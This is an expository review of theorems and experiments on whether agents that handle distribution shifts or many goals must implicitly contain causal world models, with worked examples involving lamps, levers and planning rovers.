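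"Almost all" excludes some finely tuned coincidences. For example, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies without changing its average. Shifts in that variable would never change the best decision, so we could learn nothing about it from the policies. Such cases have probability zero if the numbers that describe the environment are drawn from any smooth distribution.

The second theorem covers agents that make mistakes. If an agent's regret is at most δ in every shifted environment, its policies determine an approximate causal model, and for small δ the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

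The third theorem is the converse. A correct causal model is enough to find the best policy after any shift, for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. If each probability in the model is off by at most ε, the regret grows in proportion to ε.

Together, the theorems show that coping with these shifts is equivalent to knowing the causal model. The causal hierarchy theorem showed that observations alone almost never determine the answers to every interventional question, but an agent's good decisions under enough shifts do determine them for the variables that causally affect the utility.

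### Reading the wiring from an agent's bets

The proof works by finding how large a shift must be to change the agent's decision. The two lamps from earlier, X and Y, can illustrate this. Each is on half the time, and they match 90% of the time. X may drive Y, Y may drive X, or a hidden timer may drive both.

Suppose an agent bets on whether Y is on or off without seeing either lamp. It wins 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An observer cannot see the lamps either, but can see the agent's bets and knows that the agent always makes the best one.

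The observer uses two interventions. One holds X off, and the other holds Y on. A mixture applies the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The agent knows q but not which of the two took place. Write p for the unknown number the observer wants:

p = P(Y = off | do(X = off))

Under the mixture, Y is off with probability qp. The agent should therefore bet "off" if qp is more than 1/2 and "on" if it is less. At the value q* where the agent switches, q*p = 1/2, and so

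p = 1 / (2q*)

If X drives Y, then p is 0.9 and the agent switches at q* = 5/9. If Y drives X, or a timer drives both, holding X off does nothing to Y, so p is 0.5 and the agent keeps betting "on" until q reaches 1. The observer can find q* by trying many random values of q and counting how often the agent bets "on".

The observer then repeats the procedure with X held on, mixing in an intervention that holds Y off. If X drives Y, the observer finds that Y is off only 10% of the time when X is on. Since the figure changed from 90% to 10%, X must affect Y. In a larger system, the observer would also hold every other variable fixed, so that any remaining change had to come from a direct arrow from X to Y.

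The observer can now work backwards to a third variable, W, that may affect X. The observer holds W off, mixes this with holding Y on as before, and sees the agent switch at q* = 0.676, which means that Y is off 74% of the time when W is held off. If r is the probability that X is off when W is held off, then 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.74, which gives r = 0.8. The agent's bets on Y alone therefore show how W affects X. A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes the general argument as an induction in which the agent must know how the direct causes of its utility affect that utility, how other variables affect those causes, and so on through everything upstream.

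If X is downstream of Y, the observer learns from this method that X has no effect on Y, but not how Y affects X. That would change if the agent saw X before betting, because X would then influence the bet, and through it the winnings, and so count as upstream.

### Agents that make mistakes

An agent that tolerates some regret may switch a little too early or too late. At a given q, betting the wrong way gives an average regret of |2qp − 1|. Suppose X drives Y and the agent's regret is at most 0.05. The agent may then switch anywhere between q = 0.528 and q = 0.583, and the observer's estimate of p will fall between 0.86 and 0.95 instead of exactly 0.9.

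Errors of this size can hide weak causes. If changing X raised the chance that Y was off from 48% to 52%, the observer might estimate 50% both times. Richens and Everitt's method includes an arrow only if the evidence for it exceeds the possible error, so its graph may lack some weak arrows but will not contain false ones.

They tested a simple version of the method on 1,000 random environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions met the regret limit, and otherwise chose the better one. When the limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method still found the right causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing the direction.

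This suggests that even a fairly careless agent's choices reveal a good deal about its environment. But the simulation calculated those choices from the true environment, so it tested whether an observer can extract a causal model from good decisions, not whether training produces an agent that makes them. The environments were also very small.

### A limit on what training can achieve

If an agent's policies determine the causal model, then the data that produced those policies must determine it too. Richens and Everitt conclude that any method of training an agent to cope with shifts must implicitly solve a causal discovery problem.

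Suppose a system learns to predict condition Y from condition X using medical records in which the two tend to occur together. Then a new treatment starts curing half the cases of X early. If X causes Y, Y becomes rarer. If Y causes X, Y stays as common as before, but a patient without X is now more likely to have Y, because some of those patients had X until the treatment cured it. The old records fit both possibilities, so a system trained only on them is not guaranteed to predict Y well after the change.

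Even incomplete data from the new conditions can help. Suppose doctors start to treat Y instead, and X then becomes rarer. This shows that Y causes X, and the system could learn this from new records that mention only X.

This result supports Pearl's claim about changed environments. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, it does not rule out learning from text that reports experiments. Richens and Everitt think that training an agent for reward in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but they warn that the agent will not learn the model, and will not generalise, if the training data do not identify it.

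### Being told what has changed

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has taken place, as the doctor knows about the treatment on the new ward. Real agents often have to work this out. Richens and Everitt reply that the assumption makes their result stronger. Coping with a known shift is easier than coping with an unknown one, since an agent that does well without being told about the shift could simply ignore the information. Any knowledge an agent needs to cope with a known shift is therefore also needed to cope with an unknown one.

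How the agent adapts matters more. The mathematics covers only the policy the agent ends up with after each shift, and an agent could reach a good policy by trial and error in the new environment. In the lamp game, a simple program could try both bets many times after each change and keep the one that won more often. An observer could reconstruct the wiring from the bets the program settled on, but that information would have come from the new trials. The program had none of it beforehand and would have to start over after the next change.

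Richens and Everitt therefore focus on agents that adapt without retraining, using only what they already know and a description of the change. These agents must have the causal knowledge before the shift. This case also matters most for a planner, which has to predict the results of an action before trying it.

The theorem also requires that the best policy depend on the environment. If one decision were always right, an agent could make it every time without knowing anything about the environment. A walkthrough of the proof, *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, calls this assumption "very reasonable". The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect any part of the environment that its utility depends on, which the walkthrough calls "pretty major".

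### When actions change the environment

A bet on a lamp meets that condition because the bet does not affect the lamp. Most tasks in which a system labels images or predicts a number also meet it. But planning usually means acting to change something, and the 2024 theorem does not cover an agent that switches X on to light Y. Richens and Everitt thought the condition mainly simplified the proofs and expected that someone could remove it. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, writes that it confines the result to "a very limited set of decision tasks".

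In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that an agent that adapts to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model even in tasks with mediation, where the decision affects the utility through the environment. For example, a factory robot moves objects and uses tools to finish a job.

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, an earlier workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, illustrates the method with an agent whose decision affects a variable B, which may affect another variable, A. The agent scores 1 if its decision matches A. The observer holds B at 0, so that the decision can no longer influence A, and then proceeds as with the lamps. The agent switches at q* = 5/7, so the probability that A is 0 is 1/(2 × 5/7) = 0.7. That probability is 0.1 when the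 observer holds B at 1, so B affects A.

The method does not recover everything a planner would want to know. In the workshop version, the observer must already know the probabilities that link the decision to the variables it directly affects. In one example, a system controls a lawn sprinkler and can see what month it is. The observer already knows how rain and the sprinkler affect the grass, and learns from the system's choices how likely rain is in each month. So the observer does not learn from the system's behaviour how the sprinkler wets the grass, although that is the causal fact the system relies on most.

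This gap is smaller when the agent makes a series of decisions. Ceriscioli and Mohan apply their method to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing its environment's whole state. The observer looks at two consecutive steps and treats the earlier action as another chance variable. The method can then recover how that action affects the next state, and the observer needs prior knowledge only of effects within a single step. The result includes the full transition function, which a planner uses to predict the consequences of its actions.

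Two steps are enough only if the environment follows the same rules at every step. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's farm example, an observer who looked at two days in the rainy season would conclude that irrigation has no effect on the soil, because the soil is already soaked. The number of calculations the method requires also grows exponentially with the number of variables. The workshop version covers only agents that always choose optimally, though Ceriscioli and Mohan were working on extending it to agents with small regret.

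They also show that an observer can learn enough about a shared environment from one such agent to work out the best policies for all the other agents in it.

### Whether the premise contains the conclusion

A sceptic could say that the theorem is circular. To bet well after someone holds X off, an agent has to act as if it knew how likely Y is to be off in that case, which is an interventional prediction. If we require good decisions after every intervention, it is unsurprising that the agent has interventional knowledge.

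Earlier work on transportability, the theory of when findings from one environment carry over to another, established what causal knowledge a learner needs if all its assumptions take the form of a causal graph. Richens and Everitt point out that concluding from this that agents need causal models would be "begging the question". Neural networks can exploit many other regularities, which may be enough for good decisions in many real tasks. Their theorem therefore makes no assumptions about how the agent reasons or what data it learned from, only about how well it performs.

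The conclusion is also stronger than the premise suggests. The premise concerns only how each shift affects one quantity, the agent's utility, and the observer sees only which decision the agent prefers. The observer can still infer from these preferences all the causal relations upstream of the utility, including those between variables the agent never sees.

These replies show that the theorem isn't trivial, but the sceptic is right that the result depends heavily on its premise. Both sides of the wider debate can still accept the result. A defender of conditional prediction can describe the agent as a predictor that takes a description of the shift as one of its inputs. Richens and Everitt note that one can treat an intervention as conditioning on an added variable. The theorem shows that such a predictor would contain the same information as a causal model, but not that it needs separate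 causal machinery to produce its answers.

It does show that an agent cannot cope with all these shifts by using shortcuts that together contain less information than a causal model.

### What "has learned" means

Richens and Everitt write that the agent has learned a causal model, or more precisely that its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one. Anyone with the full policy can use it to answer any question they could answer with the causal model. The agent doesn't need to store a causal graph or consult one when it makes decisions.

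An agent in the lamp game might have only a list of rules, such as "if X was held off with probability above 5/9, and Y was held on otherwise, bet off". An observer could work out the wiring from the list, but the agent might not be able to. If someone asked it to bet on whether the two lamps would match, it would have no rule for that bet, even if an observer could calculate the right bet from the list.

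Some older results in decision theory show how to fit beliefs and goals to an agent's choices. *General agents contain world models* (2025), whose own theorem is about new goals instead of new environments, describes a related problem with these results. It may be possible to fit a world model to an agent that acts entirely at random, even though such an agent did not need to learn one. Richens and Everitt's theorem avoids this problem, because an agent that acted at random would have high regret after most shifts.

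A list of rules also soon becomes impractical. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions (leave it alone, hold it on, hold it off or reverse it). Twenty such variables allow 4²⁰, or about a trillion, combinations, not counting mixtures of them. A causal model in which each variable has at most three direct causes needs no more than 160 probabilities. An agent that handled all the combinations after limited training would almost certainly be working them out from something more compact than a list. However, the theorem does not show this or establish what form the compact version would take.

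Researchers have to look inside a system to find out what it stores. Richens and Everitt cite work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the board, although it was trained only on lists of moves. When the researchers altered that record, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when the new position was unlike anything in its training. This network stored and used a world model, but the experiment involved only one network and a game with simple rules.

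A world model may be implicit in a system's behaviour, so a robust agent has one even on the weaker reading of "has learned". The stronger reading matters for predicting what the agent could do next. Richens and Everitt suggest that an agent that learned a causal model while pursuing one goal could use it to pursue others in the same environment. This follows only if the agent can access the model itself.

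The weaker reading may still be useful for safety. Formal definitions of harm, deception and manipulation often rely on a causal model of the agent's situation, and critics have doubted that anyone could obtain such models in practice. Richens and Everitt reply that an observer could infer the model from a sufficiently robust agent's choices. Ceriscioli would like to extend this to less capable agents, whose causal beliefs may be wrong. An observer might then learn, for example, which parts of the environment an agent considers safe to manipulate, and this could help limit attempts to gain power. Recovering mistaken beliefs this way is still an open problem.

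### Agents that face fewer changes

The theorem's conclusion applies in full only to an ideal agent that can cope with every combination of changes to every variable. No real agent has to do this. A delivery robot may meet rain, roadworks and heavy traffic, but it will not have to perform well with the effect of every traffic light reversed.

Richens and Everitt accept this. They expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. They did not prove how much, and leave open which smaller sets of shifts would be enough to recover the full model.

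In the lamp example, at least, an agent needs only the causal knowledge that is relevant to the changes it might face. Suppose people sometimes hold Y on or off but never touch X. An agent that bets on Y without seeing X can then do perfectly well if it knows that Y is normally on half the time. It does not need to know whether X drives Y, because the effects of these changes do not depend on that. If people also start to hold X on or off, the agent needs to know what X does to Y.

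The hospital planner that saw each patient's severity was in a similar position, since it could answer the few interventional questions it faced from its records. How much causal knowledge a planner needs therefore depends on the variety of changes it will encounter, which is an empirical question that we cannot answer from the theorem.

Richens and Everitt also mention changes that the theorem does not cover, such as adding new variables to the environment or changing how cases are selected. For example, a doctor's causal model of known diseases will not be enough if a new disease appears. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only what an agent must know to cope with interventions. A fully general agent would have to cope with other changes too.

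### Planning when the change is unknown

Richens and Everitt's third theorem suggests building a planner by giving it a causal model and treating each possible change as an intervention on that model. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) develops this approach for agents that act repeatedly and see only part of their environment. Its example is a delivery rover that learned its policy in a city with mild weather and must now work where friction and visibility are different. A conventional planner would detect only that its plans were going badly. A planner with a causal model could represent the change as an intervention on friction, keep the rest of the model, and plan again.

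The model describes the state of the environment with several variables, each with probabilities that depend on its direct causes and the latest action. A shift changes these probabilities for one or more variables. For each variable it changes, a table gives the probabilities of replacing each value with each other value. For example, if a variable is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, a shift might turn every 3 into a 1 or a 2 with equal probability. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that for any two sets of probabilities for a variable, some table turns the first into the second.

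If the planner knows the shift, it substitutes the new probabilities and solves an ordinary planning problem. If it does not, it has to estimate the state and the shift together. Write b(s, σ) for the probability it gives to being in state s under shift σ. After it takes action a and observes o, it updates this to

b′(s′, σ) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a; σ) b(s, σ)

The symbol ∝ means the planner then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, with the shift included among the unknowns the planner learns about.

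Suppose the rover's model gives a 50% chance that the roads are icy. Its wheels slip on 10% of normal turns and 60% of icy ones. After one slip, the probability of ice rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The rover can use this in its plans and might make a test turn before taking a steep road.

Uncertainty about the rules of the environment can make planning much harder. Standard methods for POMDPs rely on the fact that the expected value of any fixed plan is a weighted average over the possible situations. Suppose a fast route is worth 10 on normal roads and nothing on ice, and a slow route is worth 6 on either. If p is the probability of ice, the fast route has an expected value of 10(1 − p) and the slow one 6. Plotted against p, these are two straight lines that cross at p = 0.4, and the best achievable value follows whichever line is higher. The best value is therefore a piecewise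 linear and convex function of p, so a planner can store it as a short list of lines instead of calculating a separate value for every possible belief.

Some kinds of uncertainty about the environment destroy this shape. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the shape remains when the unknown change is one of these shifts, for plans of any fixed length. Existing planning methods should therefore still work, although the planner has more to track, because it needs a probability for every combination of state and shift.

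Observation may not reveal exactly what changed. If a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time, someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both methods give the same proportion of heads, but the difference would matter if something else later changed how the coin falls. If the coin then always landed heads before any tampering, the first method would leave every result as heads, and the second would leave only half.

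Ceriscioli and Mohan's paper is purely theoretical and assumes a correct causal model. It shows what a planner could do with such a model, but not how the planner could learn one or how well it would cope if the model were wrong. A defender of conditional prediction could also propose training one transition model on data from many kinds of weather and letting it infer the current conditions from recent experience. A planner with that model would also learn to recognise ice. A causal planner should have an advantage when several things change in a combination absent from the training data, because it can change each mechanism separately and work out the joint effect.

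## What an agent must know to reach many goals in one environment

Many planners rarely face changes in how their environment works. A warehouse robot may spend years in the same building but receive a different order every hour. Several theorems concern how much such an agent must know to reach many goals in one environment.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system as well and as simply as possible must be a model of it. They hoped to reassure engineers that building a model was not a waste of time, and to found a "theoretical neurology", since the brain regulates an organism's survival.

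In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in a random state S, a regulator sees S and makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. For a thermostat, S is the weather, R is the heating or cooling, and Z is the temperature of the room. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that they minimise the entropy of Z. The simplest of these never randomises when a fixed response would do equally well.

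The theorem states that this regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose that on cold days a thermostat alternates between two responses, one that leaves the room at 20 degrees and one that leaves it at 15. If 20 degrees is the more common outcome overall, always choosing the first response would make the temperature more predictable, so the thermostat is not optimal. If both responses led to the same temperature, alternating between them would not make the temperature any more predictable.

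Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule from states to responses a model of the system. But the rule can assign the same response to every state. If a room is so well insulated that it stays at 18°C with the heating off, the best thermostat leaves the heating off in all weather, and its behaviour carries no information about the weather. The measure of success is also odd, because a thermostat that reliably heated the room to 350°F would count as good. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* treats the theorem as a neat result about entropy from which we learn little about models. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly objects that the principle's definition of a model covers systems that do not use one.

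Some researchers have tried to repair the theorem. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds an information bottleneck and gives conditions under which the best minimal regulator must construct a model internally. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that an observer can interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having a model. This is a weaker kind of claim, because the observer's interpretation need not match anything the agent learned.

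The insulated thermostat can ignore the weather because it has only one goal. An agent with many goals usually needs different actions for different goals, so its choices can reveal much more about what it knows.

### Finding a probability from either-or goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt use this idea to prove that if an agent reliably achieves long sequences of sub-goals, an observer can compute an approximate transition function from its policy. As with the 2024 theorem on changed environments, the agent need not store this function in any recognisable form.

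The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either immediately, on the next step or eventually. Goals can be joined in sequence or offered as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

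The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. For example, if a perfect agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ = 10%, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Suppose a robot works at a machine with a lever, and each pull releases a part with unknown probability p. An observer gives the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a red button and then get at most k parts from ten pulls, or press a green button and then get more than k. The buttons only record its choice.

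The robot cannot influence how many parts come out, so it should press the button more likely to succeed. If p is 0.7 and k is 6, green succeeds 65% of the time and red 35%. If k is 7, red succeeds 62% of the time and green 38%. A perfect robot therefore presses green for every k up to 6 and red from 7 upwards. The observer sees it switch at 7 and estimates p as 7/10. In this case, a robot with a failure rate of 10% would also have to switch at 7.

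The observer only has to see which button the robot presses for each k, and never has to watch the lever. The observer can estimate the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible result.

The robot must choose a button before it first pulls the lever, so it cannot find out p by trial and error. It has to rely on something it already learned, because looking at the machine does not help it choose. This is a difficulty for the view, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks made famous in 1991, that the world is its own best model and an intelligent agent can simply keep looking and reacting.

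### How accurate the recovered model is

If p̂ is the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each pull of the lever adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so a depth of 51 means 25 pulls and a depth of 501 means 250. The bound gives these maximum errors:

| True probability | Failure rate | Error at n = 51 | Error at n = 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
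| 0.5 | 10% | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.316 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.021 | 0.007 |

Even if an agent achieves goals of depth 501 only a tenth as often as a perfect agent would, its choices are enough to estimate a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. When the failure rate δ is small and the goal depth n is large, the error shrinks faster than the table suggests, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The theorem guarantees less about rare events. At a depth of 51, the possible error for an event with a 1% chance is twice that chance, so a competent agent may treat the event as impossible. Richens, Abel and colleagues hope that engineers can extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe, especially in environments that people understand poorly. Such a model could leave out a rare but serious accident.

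### Testing the method

The researchers tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, then compared the transition function recovered from each agent's choices with the true one.

Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and their choices allowed more accurate inferences. The average error fell from 0.171 with 500 training steps and goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 600. With only 500 steps, longer goals reduced the error only to 0.155.

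Every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem's bound requires some success at every goal, so it guarantees nothing about these agents, but the method still worked well on average.

Each agent in the experiment planned with an explicit world model. The extraction method used only the agent's choices, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour. It does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

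Much of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. After 10,000 random steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, so its estimate of a 20% chance would typically be wrong by about 0.03, close to the error the researchers measured. They also prove that the same procedure recovers an agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true, if the agent acts competently by the standards of those beliefs. An observer could therefore use the procedure to find an agent's mistaken beliefs, but only if the observer knew the environment.

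### Agents that need to know less

*General agents contain world models* also proves that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. If its goal is to get a part on the next step, it only has to know which action is most likely to release one. It will pull the lever if that works 90% of the time and the alternative 80%, and it will do the same if the figures are 9% and 8%. The observer cannot even rule out that every action has the same chance of success, so the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on any transition probability.

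This result depends on which goals the agent faces. In the lamp game, an agent also made a single bet, but the observer could learn probabilities from its bets by varying the known odds of each intervention. Nayebi similarly infers probabilities by letting an agent bet either on an event or on a lottery with known odds. With ten lotteries whose chances run from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, an agent that always chooses correctly reveals the event's probability to within 0.05. Long goals can also reveal probabilities, because the observer can vary how many successes the agent needs.

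An agent with a single long-term goal falls between these cases. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that is rewarded for being in certain states. It shows that an observer who initially knows nothing about the transition probabilities learns exactly N log₂ M bits about them from being told the best policy, where N is the number of states and M is the number of actions.

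A policy picks one of M actions in each of N states, so there are Mᴺ possible policies. By symmetry, each is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but 1/Mᴺ of those environments. This holds for any reward that varies between states, and for several ways of adding up rewards over time.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, specifying a deterministic policy takes about 46 bits. The full transition function contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits can describe it only very roughly. An agent could therefore perform one task perfectly and still have only a small part of the knowledge it would need for others.

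A policy that takes the same action in every state also conveys these 46 bits if the observer knows it is the best policy, because the information comes from knowing that it outperforms every other policy. Conant and Ashby instead took a regulator's fixed responses as evidence of a model, even when those responses did not depend on the system.

### Agents that are good at some goals and bad at others

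The 2025 theorem requires some success at every goal up to a certain depth and assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Nayebi allows the agent to randomise and requires it to do well only on average across the either-or goals.

Suppose one button leads to success with probability 1/2 + m and the other with probability 1/2 − m. If the agent presses the worse button with probability w, its regret, as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, is

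regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

When the chances are 75% and 25%, a regret of 5% means that the agent presses the wrong button only 7.5% of the time. When they are 51% and 49%, the agent could press the wrong button every time and have a regret of less than 4%. Low average regret therefore shows that the agent usually chooses correctly when the difference between the chances is large, and Nayebi uses this to derive an approximate transition function. Part of the bound on the function's average error shrinks as the goals get longer, but another part, which is proportional to the agent's average regret, does not.

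Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows random choices but still requires the agent to do well at every goal. The proof works only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose a button would have at least half a perfect agent's success rate without knowing anything about the machine.

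Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must master. The goal "at most k parts in 25 pulls, or more than k" covers more than 33 million possible orders of success and failure. Two alternatives are enough, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row, if the two lengths are varied. The error then falls in proportion to (log n)/n for perfect agents and for non-randomising agents with failure rates below one half.

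Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether it is realistic to assume that an agent succeeds at every goal. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its action from the current state and goal alone, it cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed limit short of 100% for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that is 99% as likely as a perfect agent to achieve each sub-goal is only about 5% as likely to complete a sequence of 300. For these agents, we cannot make the recovered model as accurate as we like by using longer goals while holding the failure rate fixed.

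Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, their error bound is about 0.043 at n = 51, compared with 0.105 from the 2025 theorem. At n = 501, the two bounds are almost the same.

This was tested in a maze with 625 positions. The agent found a nearly optimal route from a key to a door when both were placed where its knowledge had passed the test. It moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed where its knowledge had failed.

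The certification procedure requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference, so it is useful for auditing an agent in a simulator or a well-measured environment, but not for learning about an environment nobody understands. Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. Someone who wrongly assumed the agent was competent might then accept that model as true.

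### When the agent cannot see everything

Cifuentes proves that the recovery result still holds when the agent sees only part of its environment, and even when it sees nothing. The goals have no time limit, so a blind robot can wander at random until it has pulled the lever ten times. It needs knowledge only to choose which button to press at the start.

This works because the goals refer to the true state of the environment, so the robot can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent would not always need to know the underlying environment. The result might also fail to hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

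Nayebi instead asks what an agent must know about its future observations, and proves that it sometimes needs a memory. In the earlier example, a button unlocks a door in another room. The door might open 90% of the time if the agent has pressed the button and 10% if it has not. An agent that does not remember whether it pressed the button will make the same bet in both cases. If the cases are equally common, its average regret will be at least 44%, so an agent with lower regret must have kept some record of what it did.

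The theorem only requires the agent to remember differences that affect the bets it faces. If none of those bets involve the door, the agent can forget the button without loss.

### How causal this knowledge is

Nayebi treats the recovered transition function as interventional, which requires assuming that choosing an action is at least approximately the same as intervening. Any difference between the two, such as one caused by a hidden confounder, adds to the error bound.

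Competence shows only that the agent has the right numbers. It is still a demanding test, because it depends on the results of the agent's own actions.

The model trained on an expert who found the prize every time predicts that any box the agent opens will contain one. If the boxes were reshuffled before each try, and an agent using this model had to choose between aiming for "at most nine prizes in ten tries" and "more than nine", it would choose more than nine and succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that does well at such goals must have corrected this error, wherever its data came from.

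A transition function still omits some causal facts. Suppose an agent has one button, which resets the two lamps from earlier, X and Y. If the agent knows how often each combination of lamp states follows a press, it can plan perfectly for any goal it can pursue with the button, without knowing whether X affects Y or Y affects X.

If someone then holds X off, the agent needs to know how X and Y are connected to predict Y. *General agents contain world models* concludes from a case like this that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If the agent had a switch that held X off, its transition function would include the effect on Y, and it would need that knowledge for its ordinary goals too. The extra knowledge is therefore about interventions the agent cannot perform itself.

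Nayebi also proves that even a perfect transition function is not, in general, enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a machine has two levers, each of which releases a part half the time. A robot pulls the left lever and gets nothing. If a hidden mechanism makes the levers either both work or both fail, the right lever would have failed too. If the mechanism always makes exactly one lever work, the right lever would have succeeded. The transition function is the same in both cases, so a robot that knows only this function can plan equally well in either case but cannot tell whether it chose the wrong lever. When every action has only one possible result, the transition function is enough, because it gives the result each action would have had.

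### Which rung each kind of competence demands

Richens, Abel and colleagues suggest that their result and the 2024 theorem point to "an agential version of Pearl's causal hierarchy", in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. The results so far fit together as follows.

| What the agent can do | What it must know | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve goals on the next step | Which action is most likely to work | Intervention, but only a ranking of its own actions |
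| Collect one kind of reward | A small part of the transition function | Intervention, in part |
| Achieve many long sequences of goals | Most of the transition function | Intervention, for its own actions |
| Cope with every local change to its environment | A causal model of everything that affects its utility | Intervention, for all those variables |
| Judge what another action would have done in a past case | How the same chance events would have affected each action | Counterfactuals |

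All of these abilities concern the effects of actions, so none is purely associational. But if the agent sees everything relevant, good conditional predictions supply all the knowledge in the first three rows. For an agent that pursues new goals in a familiar environment, the theorems therefore support both the view that an ordinary transition model is enough and the opposing view that the model must be right about interventions.

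A separate causal model becomes more useful when the agent faces interventions it has never made, which can happen even if the environment stays the same. If engineers give the warehouse robot a new tool, its old transition function doesn't cover actions that use the tool. To predict the results of those actions before trying them, the robot must know something about how the things the tool moves or alters affect everything else.

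## Controlled experiments on learning causes from passive data

The theorems about changed environments and many goals show what a capable agent must know, but not how it could have learned it. To test whether a system reasons about causes or only recites causal facts from its training data, as in the causal parrots argument, some researchers build small artificial worlds and generate all the training data themselves. They can then leave out a causal fact and check whether the system finds it anyway.

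### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to be a scientist just by reading a textbook about past experiments. They argue that this is possible in principle, using a task with two phases. The agent first intervenes on each variable in turn and observes what changes, then uses what it found to pursue a goal.

Suppose an agent learns by behavioural cloning from an expert who always works this way. The first phase is easy to imitate because the routine is the same for every causal graph. If the agent carries out the routine on an unfamiliar system, it will collect interventional data about that system, even though it had never intervened on anything before. It then has enough information to choose well in principle, but only an experiment can show whether a trained network will do so.

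This does not conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent learns a method from the recordings but gets its causal facts about the new system from its own interventions.

### A cause that never appears in training

Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument in a world with five variables, A to E. Each episode has a new causal graph with new arrow strengths. The agent gets five turns to experiment. On each turn it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and sees all five values before and after. The agent is then told which variable to make as large as possible.

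In the training recordings, D never affected E, either directly or through other variables, although a common cause could make the two correlated. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E. An agent that had memorised which variables affected E in training would have ignored D. The network's design did not treat the variables as interchangeable, since each had its own inputs and actions.

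The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Cruder strategies can also earn a fair amount, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those of four such strategies. Two relied on correlations with the goal variable, and one of these controlled for the other variables. Another repeated whichever experiment had produced the highest value of the goal variable. The last repeated the experiment that had changed the goal variable most, but reversed the sign of the intervention if the goal variable had fallen. The agent's choices matched the optimal ones significantly more closely than they matched those of any of the four strategies.

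Agents needed to experiment during the test to do well. When a period of watching replaced the experiments in both training and testing, they did much worse, even on the kinds of graph they had trained on, though still better than with neither.

Generalisation also depended on the variety of the training data. The original recordings covered 1,277 graph structures. Agents trained on 428 structures generalised less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly on new graphs and got worse as training went on. Agents that see too few systems seem to learn about those particular systems rather than how to investigate new ones.

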